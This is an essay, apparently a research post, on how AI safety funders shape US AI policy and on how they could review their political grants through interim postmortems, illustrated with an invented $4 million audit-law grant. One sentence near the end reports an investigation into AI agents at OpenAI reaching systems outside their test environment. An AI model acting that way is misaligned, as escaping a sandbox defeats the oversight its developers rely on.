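If Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion. Other donors would lose money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's early investors include Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. A policy group with grants from three of these funders is therefore less secure than it looks. Stan (2026) similarly argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the budgets of groups scrutinising AI companies increasingly depend on those companies' value.

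The shared exposure is also a conflict of interest, because a law that slowed AI development could reduce the wealth of the donors who paid to promote it. This doesn't show that any donor has turned down a grant for that reason, and Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. But a group that wants to stop AI development can approach few large donors who wouldn't lose money if it succeeded.

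Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS that more than $200 million of that came from other donors. This is up to a fifth of the total, but we can't count it as leverage without knowing what those donors would otherwise have funded.

### California: a veto, then a weaker law

The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister charity had received grants from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. It passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53.

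| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write, publish and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
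| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation for a first violation that causes harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a funder judging the work in late 2024, the veto was a fairly encouraging defeat. In its first year, a new and contested proposal had needed only the governor's signature to become law. The campaign had also shown where the major AI companies stood. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round after lawmakers accepted some of its suggestions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account.

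SB 53 is the best evidence that the earlier campaign achieved something. Advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored it, and Wiener was still championing the cause. But other causes were important too. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced he would work with outside experts on new rules. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Congress had also failed to pass a national standard, which left California free to act.

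The failed bill probably helped cause the experts' report, since Newsom announced the work while explaining why he had rejected the bill. If so, the groups behind SB 1047 would deserve some credit for SB 53 even if they had done nothing in 2025. It is harder to say whether they made the final law stronger than the one Newsom would have accepted anyway. The law left out most of what the companies had objected to, and a governor who wanted to appear active on AI might have signed a transparency law without a campaign. The votes can't settle this, but drafts, letters and interviews with Newsom's staff could help.

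### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

A second large state with similar rules is a good sign that the idea can spread, but it is not an independent success. Some of the same groups supported both laws, and California's law made New York's easier to sign. The industry also seems able to accept the result. Leading the Future, a political network funded largely by AI investors and OpenAI's president, told CNBC that it supports the RAISE Act, although it spent about $8 million to keep one of the law's main authors, Assemblymember Alex Bores,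 out of Congress. Opponents may accept a law because the campaign for it has won or because the law no longer requires much.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By then, its supporters had cut it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).

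AI safety groups lobbied against the ban, but so did many others. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors who wanted to protect their states' powers. Children's groups feared losing online safety laws, and musicians feared losing protection against AI copies of their voices. The ban had no chance after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated the five-year compromise, abandoned it a day before the vote because it might weaken protections for children and artists.

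The margin exaggerates opposition to the ban, because Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote is good evidence that a broad coalition could defeat this version of the ban, but weak evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate catastrophic risks from AI.

The safety groups probably contributed, if only by alerting others early, but Blackburn's reasons suggest the groups were not decisive. Suppose the ban had an 80% chance of failing without them and an 85% chance with them. They would then deserve credit for adding five percentage points to the chance of defeat, rather than for the whole defeat. That could still justify a large grant if the state laws are valuable.

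### More attempts to override the states

Supporters of a single national standard kept trying. Congressional leaders considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill in late 2025 but dropped the idea. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Next Web (2026) reported that the White House then tried to offer Congress federal online safety rules in exchange for overriding the states, but had no deal by July 2026.

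Each defeat delayed the question without settling it. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of passing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five would pass. A funder who paid to block the first attempt should therefore value the defeat as a delay, unless there is reason to think the states' power is now safe.

Some legislators want far stronger federal rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced development. Reason magazine objected that it would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill hasn't become law, and its introduction is little evidence of whether a ban will ever pass. But it shows that an idea once confined to a few activists now has sponsors in both houses. Whether more members, particularly Republicans,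 sponsor it in the next Congress will be better evidence.

### What the polls measure

Americans were worried about AI before most of this money arrived. Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about it in 2023, up from 37% in 2021. The share was 50% in 2025, so concern had not become more common after two years of growing advocacy.

Voters' concern about AI may have become more intense. In an exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more voters said the same about corruption, the cost of living and some other issues. The poll also prompted voters with the issue instead of letting them raise it themselves. And because it asked about AI and data centres together, someone angry about a data centre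 near their home would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI.

On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though local worries about electricity and land are enough to explain much of this result. AI was clearly a political issue by late 2026, but a funder whose grantees work on catastrophic risk still needs to know whether voters would name that risk without prompting, and which law they would want in response.

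### The 2026 elections

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported for Axios that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates by mid-October. Little of this should be counted as philanthropy, because US charities can't take part in election campaigns. The money came from individuals, political nonprofits and super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates).

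The main pro-safety network is Public First. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic is a major donor but barred the use of its money on elections. Public First's chief opponent was Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million.

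Their biggest fight was over a House seat in New York City, where Bores ran in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). So even if the $15 million had won Bores the seat, AI policy would have gained only the difference between two supporters of the same law.

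The money was also meant to show politicians that they would have help if the industry attacked them. Public First's Brad Carson said after the loss that the fight had made AI safety a more salient issue. In an article that Encode republished, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Both men had an interest in taking the positions they did, but Carson's claim can be checked by counting how many new legislators sponsor strong AI bills in 2027 and seeing whether they faced a similar threat.

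The November results looked much better for the safety side. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts them by network:

| Network | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards, with support from both parties | Four named Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
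| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Make AI industry money a liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The last result has been reported as 11 wins out of 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Suppose Republicans in such races would have lost 85% of the time without the spending and 90% with it. If the races were independent, all nine would lose 23% of the time without the spending and 39% with it. That makes nine losses only about 1.7 times as likely with the spending, and the ratio would be lower still because one national swing affected every race. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, is more interesting because that swing can't explain it, but it is one race.

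Public First backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats generally won and its Republicans generally lost, so party seems to have mattered much more than Public First's support. Leading the Future's three competitive candidates were also Republicans, so its losses are weak evidence that voters punished AI money.

Win rates can also overstate what spending achieved. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Funders should ask for results in close races only, and for the result that was expected before any money was spent.

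One clearer gain is that Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress. But the losses among Republicans backed by Public First may make federal bills harder to pass. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, which the climate campaigners never got, and a Republican president can veto a bill that only Democrats want.

### Influence over which policy?

Suppose a reviewer could prove that grants had caused SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Senate vote. The grants would have been influential, but whether they were successful depends on whether those policies make a catastrophe less likely. AI safety funders don't agree on that:

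| If the best policy is... | SB 53 | Defeat of the state-law ban | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or stopping advanced AI | A small step, or a substitute for real limits | Keeps stronger state laws possible | Close to the goal |
| Transparency rules | A success | Protects that success | Possibly a distraction that divides supporters |
| No new AI law | A cost | A missed chance to prevent many costs | A serious danger |

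People who want to slow AI argue that researchers need time to learn how to control it. Their critics answer that a slowdown in one country would let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a related dispute over whether to persuade companies to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead.

Supporters of transparency hope that published plans and incident reports will show governments which stronger rules they need. But politicians may then consider the matter closed, a danger Teles and Schmitt saw in modest reforms. Even some people who want regulation oppose going much further. In another article republished by Encode, the group's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, argued against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models, and stressed the need to keep monitoring models after release. Neil Chilson, a former technologist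 at the Federal Trade Commission, said that prior approval would create "a false sense of security".

The disagreement over whether a law would work matters more than most evidence about a grantee's influence. Suppose a law would do $100 million of good if it works and $100 million of harm if it backfires. A funder who sees a 70% chance that it works should value it at $40 million, while one who sees a 45% chance should value it at minus $10 million. If evidence showed that a grantee had doubled the law's chance of passing, the first funder should conclude that the grantee doubled the expected gain, and the second that it doubled the expected loss.

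### The OpenAI grant

The clearest example of this problem is Open Philanthropy's 2017 recommendation of $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed personal ties, including Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to co-found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

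Open Philanthropy's grant made up almost a quarter of the about $130 million in donations that OpenAI says it received as a nonprofit. Critics argue that the grant gave money and respectability to a company that went on to start a commercial race with ChatGPT in 2022, and that Open Philanthropy therefore helped bring closer the dangerous AI it was worried about.

Defenders reply that OpenAI would have grown anyway. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times the grant. A board seat gave someone concerned about safety a say in the laboratory's early decisions. OpenAI also employed researchers who later did important safety work there and elsewhere. In 2023 the board was still independent enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, although he returned within days.

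None of this settles whether the grant reduced risk. The money probably had little effect on OpenAI's growth, given how much Microsoft later invested. The board seat could have had a larger effect, but judging it would require records of what Karnofsky changed. Even if those records showed that the grant had helped OpenAI, people might still disagree about whether it reduced risk, because some think OpenAI's rise made AI safer and others think it made AI more dangerous. For a bet like this, the funder's dated record also needs to include the direction of the effect it expects.

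### Has the network distorted policy?

Critics have accused AI safety funders both of serving the AI companies and of trying to cripple them. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another nonprofit, for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Some critics said the funding drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and toward speculative disasters, and that licensing rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) warns more generally against letting companies that want to shape regulation pay for politics and safety initiatives.

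Astral Codex Ten answered the charge of protecting large companies by pointing out that three of the largest had opposed SB 1047. Their opposition is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, which supported the final bill, has helped to fund Public First and has close ties to several safety donors. A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also benefit from it. The fairest test is whether the funded groups ever push for rules that Anthropic opposes, and how their donors react if they do.

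A broader democratic objection is that very rich people shouldn't have this much influence over public policy, whatever their goals. The political theorist Rob Reich, who debated Coefficient Giving's chief executive in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, has long argued that large foundations exercise power without answering to voters. But he has also defended them as a way to pay for long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid, and preparing for severe AI risks could be one such experiment. Disclosure would answer part of the objection by letting the public see who paid for which advice.

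The record also includes a backlash. Leading the Future appeared two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and one month after the Senate vote, and its first target was the law's author. Curi reports that Trump's allies have since attacked Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, the movement many of the donors come from. A funder who claims credit for the state laws should also accept some responsibility for this reaction, as in the case of the reform prosecutors.

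There are reasonably strong replies to this criticism. The industry already had a model for political spending in Fairshake and might have copied it whatever safety groups did. The backlash has also been unpopular. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. So far the backlash has probably done the safety groups little harm among voters. It may have done more among Republican officials, but that could become clear only when a bill needs their votes.

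### The Center for AI Policy

A funder's judgment matters most to a group when the funder turns it down. The Center for AI Policy, a small organisation in Washington, tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that its usual donors had declined to continue funding it and that it would close unless it found money within 30 days. It later closed. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety spending that year, so a general shortage of money can't explain the donors' decision.

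Green-Lowe argued that the centre was doing important work well, and that losing it would damage relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. A post-mortem published that September, *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, blamed both hiring mistakes at the centre and funders who set too high a bar for advocacy and preferred to pay for research.

Green-Lowe said that, despite several conversations, donors had told him only that the centre was less valuable than other things they could fund. No major funder seems to have published a fuller reply. Funders may have had good reasons for that judgment. Congressional staff could have told them in confidence that the centre was ineffective, or they may have thought its proposals too ambitious and likely to harm other groups. A funder can't always disclose such reasons without hurting people.

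When funders don't explain a refusal, outsiders can't tell whether it was sound or biased. Some commenters suspected that donors with money in AI companies avoid groups that would slow those companies down. Others deferred to the large funders without knowing their reasons. Several refusals may also have reflected one shared opinion rather than independent judgments.

Green-Lowe's wider prediction has not held up well. Within about a year of the closure, Public First had raised $80 million for advocacy, and AI safety had more champions in Congress than before. This suggests the field could replace the centre, but it doesn't mean that closing it was right. A small grant might have preserved useful relationships during the fights over state laws. The people who would know are mostly congressional staff, and nobody has publicly asked them.

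## How AI safety funders could run an interim postmortem

A reviewer could interview those congressional staff in a week or two. A funder that routinely arranged such interviews before the final outcome of a campaign was known would be running interim postmortems. These are structured reviews of what happened with a grant or portfolio, why it happened, and whether the decision to fund it was sound. AI safety funders seem to publish very few, but several funders have tried parts of the idea.

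### What funders have tried

Open Philanthropy at first expected to publish an in-depth review of how each grant performed. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018) explains why it dropped the idea. Most of its grants were long shots, so a single failure taught it little, and policy groups rarely succeeded or failed clearly within the life of one grant. Instead, staff phoned each grantee about every six months and noted changes in how much they expected the grant to achieve, lessons about how to give, and major milestones that had probably made the world better or worse. When a grant came up for renewal, staff scored the predictions they had made at the start.

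These light check-ins could still produce frank conclusions. One grantee placed 58 Haitian farmers in seasonal jobs in the United States, against a goal of 150, and Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant. Two of the farms later secured visas for 59 Haitians without the grant. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million to campaigns that won promises from over 200 US companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Davis acknowledged that much or all of this success may have been inevitable after some early pledges, which came before the funding.

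Davis was right that one failed long shot is weak evidence about the odds. But a reviewer can also check whether the original reasons were sound, whether the grantee reported accurately and whether the work did harm, even without a clear win or loss. Under the 2018 policy, the people who had recommended the grants did most of the checking, and Open Philanthropy gave priority to publishing unusually clear results. Outsiders therefore learned little about how its ordinary policy grants had gone.

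GiveWell has moved towards more review. In July 2025 it published its first "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it believes two or three years later. The table combines results from GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* and GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026):

| Grant | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to carers in Nigeria who have children vaccinated | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900, because each child cost about $20 to enrol instead of $40 |
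| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A for children in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450, because fewer children lacked vitamin A and more already received it |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers at water points | About half of people using them | About a third as many users as expected |
| Results for Development: help for Tanzania's government in supplying an antibiotic | More health facilities with the drug in stock | About as cost-effective as expected |

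GiveWell chose its first lookbacks partly because the grants were large or the findings could inform upcoming decisions, so we can't treat them as a fair sample. It approved 131 grants in the year to January 2026, far more than it has reviewed in total. Its reviews can also be wrong. Twelve days after publishing the first two, GiveWell found a mistake and raised its estimate for all its New Incentives funding from about 27,000 deaths averted to about 45,000. It also called the original presentation misleading, because those totals included money that New Incentives had not yet spent.

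The chlorine review shows why a funder needs evidence that the grantee did not collect. Evidence Action's monitoring had looked good, but a separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine use in some of the same areas. GiveWell then paid an outside team to repeat the measurements with the same written protocol. GiveWell concluded that most of the discrepancy came from departures from the protocol, such as how staff chose households or read the test results. Honest mistakes can produce a large discrepancy, because four errors that each inflate a figure by a third will together more than triple it.

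The Tanzanian grant is the closest to policy work. The government had asked for help because it already wanted to stock more of the antibiotic amoxicillin, so it might have done so without the grant. Supply rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022. GiveWell also tracked several medicines that the grant did not cover, and their supply rose more slowly, which is some evidence that the grant helped. Adam Salisbury, who led the review, went to Tanzania and asked health officials what the grantee had done. They said it had rebuilt the model they used to predict demand. Salisbury found this credible but thought it hard to know what would have happened without the grant. A reviewer of a state AI campaign could copy the method by comparing the grantee's bill with other technology bills in the same legislature.

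The nearest precedent in AI safety is an outsider's review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). It examined 23 grants worth $803,650 from a fund that supported mostly speculative projects, including work on AI safety. The grantees had had at least two years to produce results. Sempere searched briefly for each one online and judged 11 grants at least as successful as expected and six less successful. He found very little information about the remaining six, which had received 36% of the money. The share of grants that met expectations was therefore between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded. Some of the missing results turned out to be unpublished or hard to find, so an outsider's online search cannot replace a review by someone with access to the grantees.

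Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private because a wrong or harsh one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He shared them with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done the exercise.

According to *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (Lewars, 2026), 13 of 22 major donors surveyed by Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 were "earning to give", meaning that they work partly in order to donate, and the 13 included four of the six who worked at leading AI companies. Even if the 22 were a random sample of such donors, the true share could be from about 36% to 79%. Lewars runs the advisory firm behind the climate milestones described earlier, and the firm sells this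 kind of monitoring. The survey suggests that this uncertainty is common among individual donors, but it doesn't show what the staff of large funders know.

### Before the money goes out

A funder should choose the review date and the decision rule when it makes the grant. Otherwise it can schedule the review just after a win, or decide after a loss that it never expected much. The date depends on when the benefits should appear. Julie Faller, a programme director at GiveWell, would wait longer for grants meant to change what a government does, but also sees value in reviewing early enough to notice repeated mistakes. For state legislation, the end of the second legislative session is a sensible compromise. The review should come several months before the money runs out, so that a grantee who loses the funding has time to look for other funders.

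The decision rule should state how much good the next grant would have to do for the funder to renew in full or in part, rather than stop. It should also list findings that would end the funding whatever the estimated benefit. If no plausible finding would end the funding, the review can do little to inform the renewal decision, and the funder should admit that it is paying for the review only to learn.

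The funder then needs to preserve its original case for the grant and its dated forecasts. That case will usually come from the grant's strongest supporter. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) explains that, with a few exceptions, the manager most excited about each grant summarized the reasons for it. Someone else should therefore add the best case against the grant before the funder decides. The funder should also interview a few officials about the issue at this stage, because a reviewer can't reconstruct two years later what those officials thought before the campaign began.

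A funder can't review every grant in depth, but it should choose which ones to review before seeing how they went. Suppose it makes 130 grants a year, ten of them above $3 million. It could review all ten and a random 12 of the other 120. The large grants account for much of the money, and the random sample can reveal problems among the smaller ones. If a fifth of the small grants had gone badly, the sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them. Twelve grants are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but every grantee and programme officer would know that their grant might be reviewed.

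Someone outside the funder should draw the sample from a complete list of its grants. Outsiders could check the list for omissions against Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, though it won't include grants that nobody disclosed.

### During and after the review

The reviewers should have no current or recent funding from the funder, the grantee or its close rivals, and should agree not to seek any for a couple of years. They also need proper pay, which should be a fixed fee because a share of future grants would give them a reason to recommend renewal. Lightcone Commons, a platform that connects donors with people who evaluate grants, gives evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. At that rate, the fee for reviewing a $4 million grant would be $80,000, enough for three reviewers to work 12 days each at $2,000 a day, with $8,000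 left for travel.

Before interviewing anyone, the reviewers should write down what else could explain the results and what evidence each explanation would leave, as in process tracing. After hearing a persuasive story from the grantee, they will find it harder to think of other explanations.

They should then interview opponents and neutral officials as well as allies, and choose most of the interviewees themselves. Useful neutral sources include committee lawyers, budget analysts and the staff of legislators who never took a side. Lewars has found it "surprisingly effective" to phone congressional staff and ask how influential a group was.

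The reviewers should also look most closely at where the work went badly. When GiveWell reviewed a distribution of malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, it prioritised places where earlier campaigns had had problems. Interviewers heard about fraud, favouritism and people using nets to build rafts, but the review found the grant about as cost-effective as expected, or slightly more. A policy reviewer could start with the first state where the bill failed.

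The funder should keep a separate log of harms, starting on the day it makes the grant. The log should include opponents the campaign provoked, allies whose bills it delayed, and clauses it accepted that could block stronger laws. Without a log, reviewers may miss these harms, because the people affected have no reason to report them to the funder.

Reviewers should also separate surprises the funder could have foreseen from those it could not. Salisbury treats the Covid-19 pandemic, which delayed the Tanzanian project, as unpredictable. But when a presidential election delayed a malaria vaccine grant in Kenya, he thinks GiveWell should have anticipated it. By the same standard, an AI funder should expect elections, vetoes and industry lobbying, but it would be unfair to blame it for not predicting a particular scandal.

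The funder should publish a summary with the original forecasts, the results, the main rival explanations, the harms and any dissent among the reviewers. In the summary, it should also state what findings would have led it to stop and how close the evidence came, so readers can see whether the review could have ended differently. The funder should give drafts, emails and interview notes to an outside custodian, such as a university archive, that will keep them confidential but let a later reviewer read them.

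Finally, the funder needs to check the reviewers' own judgment. Reviewers should make dated forecasts, which the funder scores when the results are in. It takes many reviews to show who has good judgment, so the funder could also give one case in ten to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's verdict. Frequent disagreement would show that the verdicts depend on who wrote them. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* is a precedent for this kind of outside check. It credited GiveWell with progress on reviewing its forecasts, but still called for clearer grant evaluations and better reasons for subjective figures.

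### An invented $4 million grant

Suppose that in January 2027 a funder gives $4 million over two years to a new group that will campaign in five states for laws requiring large AI developers to pay for outside safety audits. California's vetoed SB 1047 included this requirement, but SB 53 left it out. The funder values the first such law at $100 million, after allowing for the chance that Congress overrides it. It thinks the grant will raise the chance of such a law passing by the end of 2030 from 15% to 25%, a gain worth $10 million.

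The funder sets the review for 1 July 2028 and writes down its rule for renewing the grant. It will renew in full if the reviewers think another $4 million would add at least 8 percentage points to the chance of a law, which would be worth twice the cost. It will pay for one more year if their estimate is between 4 and 8 points, and stop if it is below 4. It will also stop if no committee in any state has voted for an audit bill, or if the group has supported a bill that prevents stricter rules later.

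| By 30 June 2028 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators introduce audit bills in at least three states | 80% | Yes, one in each of four states |
| Committees in at least two states vote for a bill | 40% | Yes, in two |
| One chamber of a legislature passes a bill | 25% | Yes |
| A Republican is the lead sponsor in at least one state | 30% | No |
| A governor signs a law | 8% | No |

The campaign has done somewhat better than forecast, but the group may not be the reason. The three reviewers are a retired legislative lawyer, a political scientist and a former insurance lobbyist. Before their first interview, they write down two rival explanations for the result: a widely reported AI accident frightened legislators, or sponsors revived the California bill.

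Next they look at 30 other technology bills in the same states that had no funded campaign. Six of them, or 20%, won a committee vote, compared with two of the group's four. If each of the group's bills had also had a 20% chance, at least two would have won a vote about 18% of the time, so the comparison favours the group only weakly.

The reviewers then interview 24 people, including six opponents, but can't determine who supplied the audit clause in the bill that passed a chamber. The clause closely matches a draft that the group deposited with the custodian four months before the bill appeared, but both texts resemble California's SB 1047. The sponsor's aide says she worked from that bill. The committee's nonpartisan lawyer remembers using a memo from the group but can't find it. The reviewers began with a 50% chance that the group had supplied the clause. They judge the combined evidence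 to be twice as likely if the group supplied it than if it didn't, so they raise their estimate to 67%.

The answer matters because it is evidence of whether legislators use the group's work. If the group supplied the clause, the reviewers think another $4 million would raise the chance of a law by 9 percentage points. If it didn't, they think the money would add 5. They put the chance that the group supplied it at 67%, so the expected gain is 7.7 points. The harm log also records that a children's online safety bill lost its hearing when the committee took up the audit bill. The reviewers value that loss at $500,000, which is equal to half a point, and assume another grant would do similar harm. Subtracting it lowers the expected gain to 7.2 points.

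The rule therefore gives the group one more year, at $2 million. The group would have kept its funding even if the reviewers had been certain that it did not supply the clause, because the estimate would still have been 4.5 points. For a full renewal, they would have needed to be about 88% sure that it did. To help settle this, the reviewers will ask the sponsor for the drafting file when she leaves office in January.

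One reviewer dissents, valuing the law at only $40 million because he thinks audits would mainly protect large companies that can afford them. On that figure, another $4 million would produce about $2.6 million of net benefit, and even proof that the group wrote the clause would raise this to only $3.1 million. The funder publishes the dissent because it could change the decision more than any new fact about the drafting. The reviewers also record a 30% chance that one of the five states will have an audit law by the end of 2030, and the funder will score that forecast then.

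### What grantees could object to

Grantees may reasonably fear the extra work. A commenter with experience inside an organisation told Lewars that even an annual milestone report usually takes more than half a day, and that the work grows when several funders want different indicators. A postmortem takes much more work, because the grantee has to find documents and sit for interviews. The funder should pay for that time, and funders who support the same group should share one review.

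AI tools can also reduce the cost. GiveWell used them to process its interviews about malaria nets, which it said it could not have done before, though staff still had to check the tools' work in the accompanying analysis. For a $40,000 grant to one person, the objection still holds, and most such grants should get no more than a short form unless the random draw selects them. The funder then can't claim that any particular small grant succeeded and can only make a rough claim about the whole group.

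Political access is harder to protect. A confidential file helps only after an official has agreed to talk. Charbel's organisation, for example, works mostly through private memos to one policymaker at a time, so a reviewer's phone call could itself reveal the relationship. The reviewer should wait until the official has left the post, or rely on dated documents. Until the claim is verified, the summary should list it as unverified. A group whose main achievements are all unverified may still deserve money from a funder who knows it well, but outsiders have no reason to accept its account.

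Opponents will read whatever a funder publishes. They could quote the harm log in a campaign advertisement, and a court or a congressional committee could demand the confidential file, so no funder should promise its witnesses complete secrecy. A funder can reasonably withhold plans for a bill that is still under consideration and publish them after the session ends. The case for withholding its own forecasts, reasons and mistakes is much weaker, because they reveal little about tactics. If it withholds those too, readers should suspect that it is protecting its reputation rather than the campaign. Leaving out all the harms would damage its credibility even more, because the summary would then look like publicity.

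Targets can distort the work they are meant to measure. For example, a grantee might arrange a hearing with a friendly committee chair just to meet one. Even a target that sounds substantial can mislead. In the discussion of Lewars's article, one participant recalled a group that boasted of placing the author of an AI safety memo for the National Security Council, although the administration had already ignored the memo and done the opposite.

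A rule based on the reviewers' estimate of future value is harder to manipulate than a list of targets, and it lets a group change its plans. The Tanzanian grantee, for example, also helped the government forecast demand for bed nets and HIV drugs, which GiveWell had not expected. But such a rule depends on judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check than a count of votes. In the example, the group still needed one committee vote somewhere to avoid stopping, so it had some pressure to stage one. The reviewers could reduce that pressure by asking opponents whether they had taken the vote seriously.

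### Too few reviewers and too little time

AI safety is a small field with a few dominant funders, so people who know it well often have a conflict of interest. Sempere had to leave out five of 28 grants for this reason. In September 2026, The Next Web described an investigation into how AI agents at OpenAI had reached systems outside their test environment. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with the chief scientist of an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. That organisation may be independent enough to examine OpenAI, but it could not credibly review Coefficient Giving.

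Much of a policy postmortem doesn't require knowledge of AI. A retired committee lawyer can trace where a clause in a bill came from, and an evaluator from public health can interview lobbyists. But few people without ties to the AI safety field or the AI industry can judge well whether a law would make AI safer. For that question, a funder can hire two technical advisers who disagree with each other, disclose who pays them, and leave the final report to the independent reviewers. Readers should still trust the findings about what the grantee did more than the findings about the law's effect on safety.

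A funder can only learn whether a campaign has moved minds by asking the people concerned, preferably before and after it. Some advocates may say that AI is moving too fast for an interim postmortem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that policymakers are paying attention only briefly, that a catastrophe may be a few years away, and that funders should judge AI governance work "by minds moved, not by clever papers". The author, who admits to a stake in the question, may be right about the urgency, but funders would still have to ask people in order to apply that standard.

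Fast change is also a reason to review sooner. If Congress overrode state AI laws next spring, the group in the example would need a new plan, and a review in July 2028 would be too late to help. The funder could agree in advance that a federal override, the loss of the group's director or a serious AI accident would trigger a two-week review with perhaps eight interviews. A short review will miss things, particularly slow harms, so it should decide only the next few months of funding.

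When a decisive vote is days away, the funder may have to pay before investigating. It can still write one page with the chance of success, the main reason for the grant, the best objection and a review date. A later reviewer could use that page to judge the funder's reasoning, though not whether a longer investigation would have found a problem. Without that page, outsiders should give little weight to the funder's later account of why the grant was a good bet.
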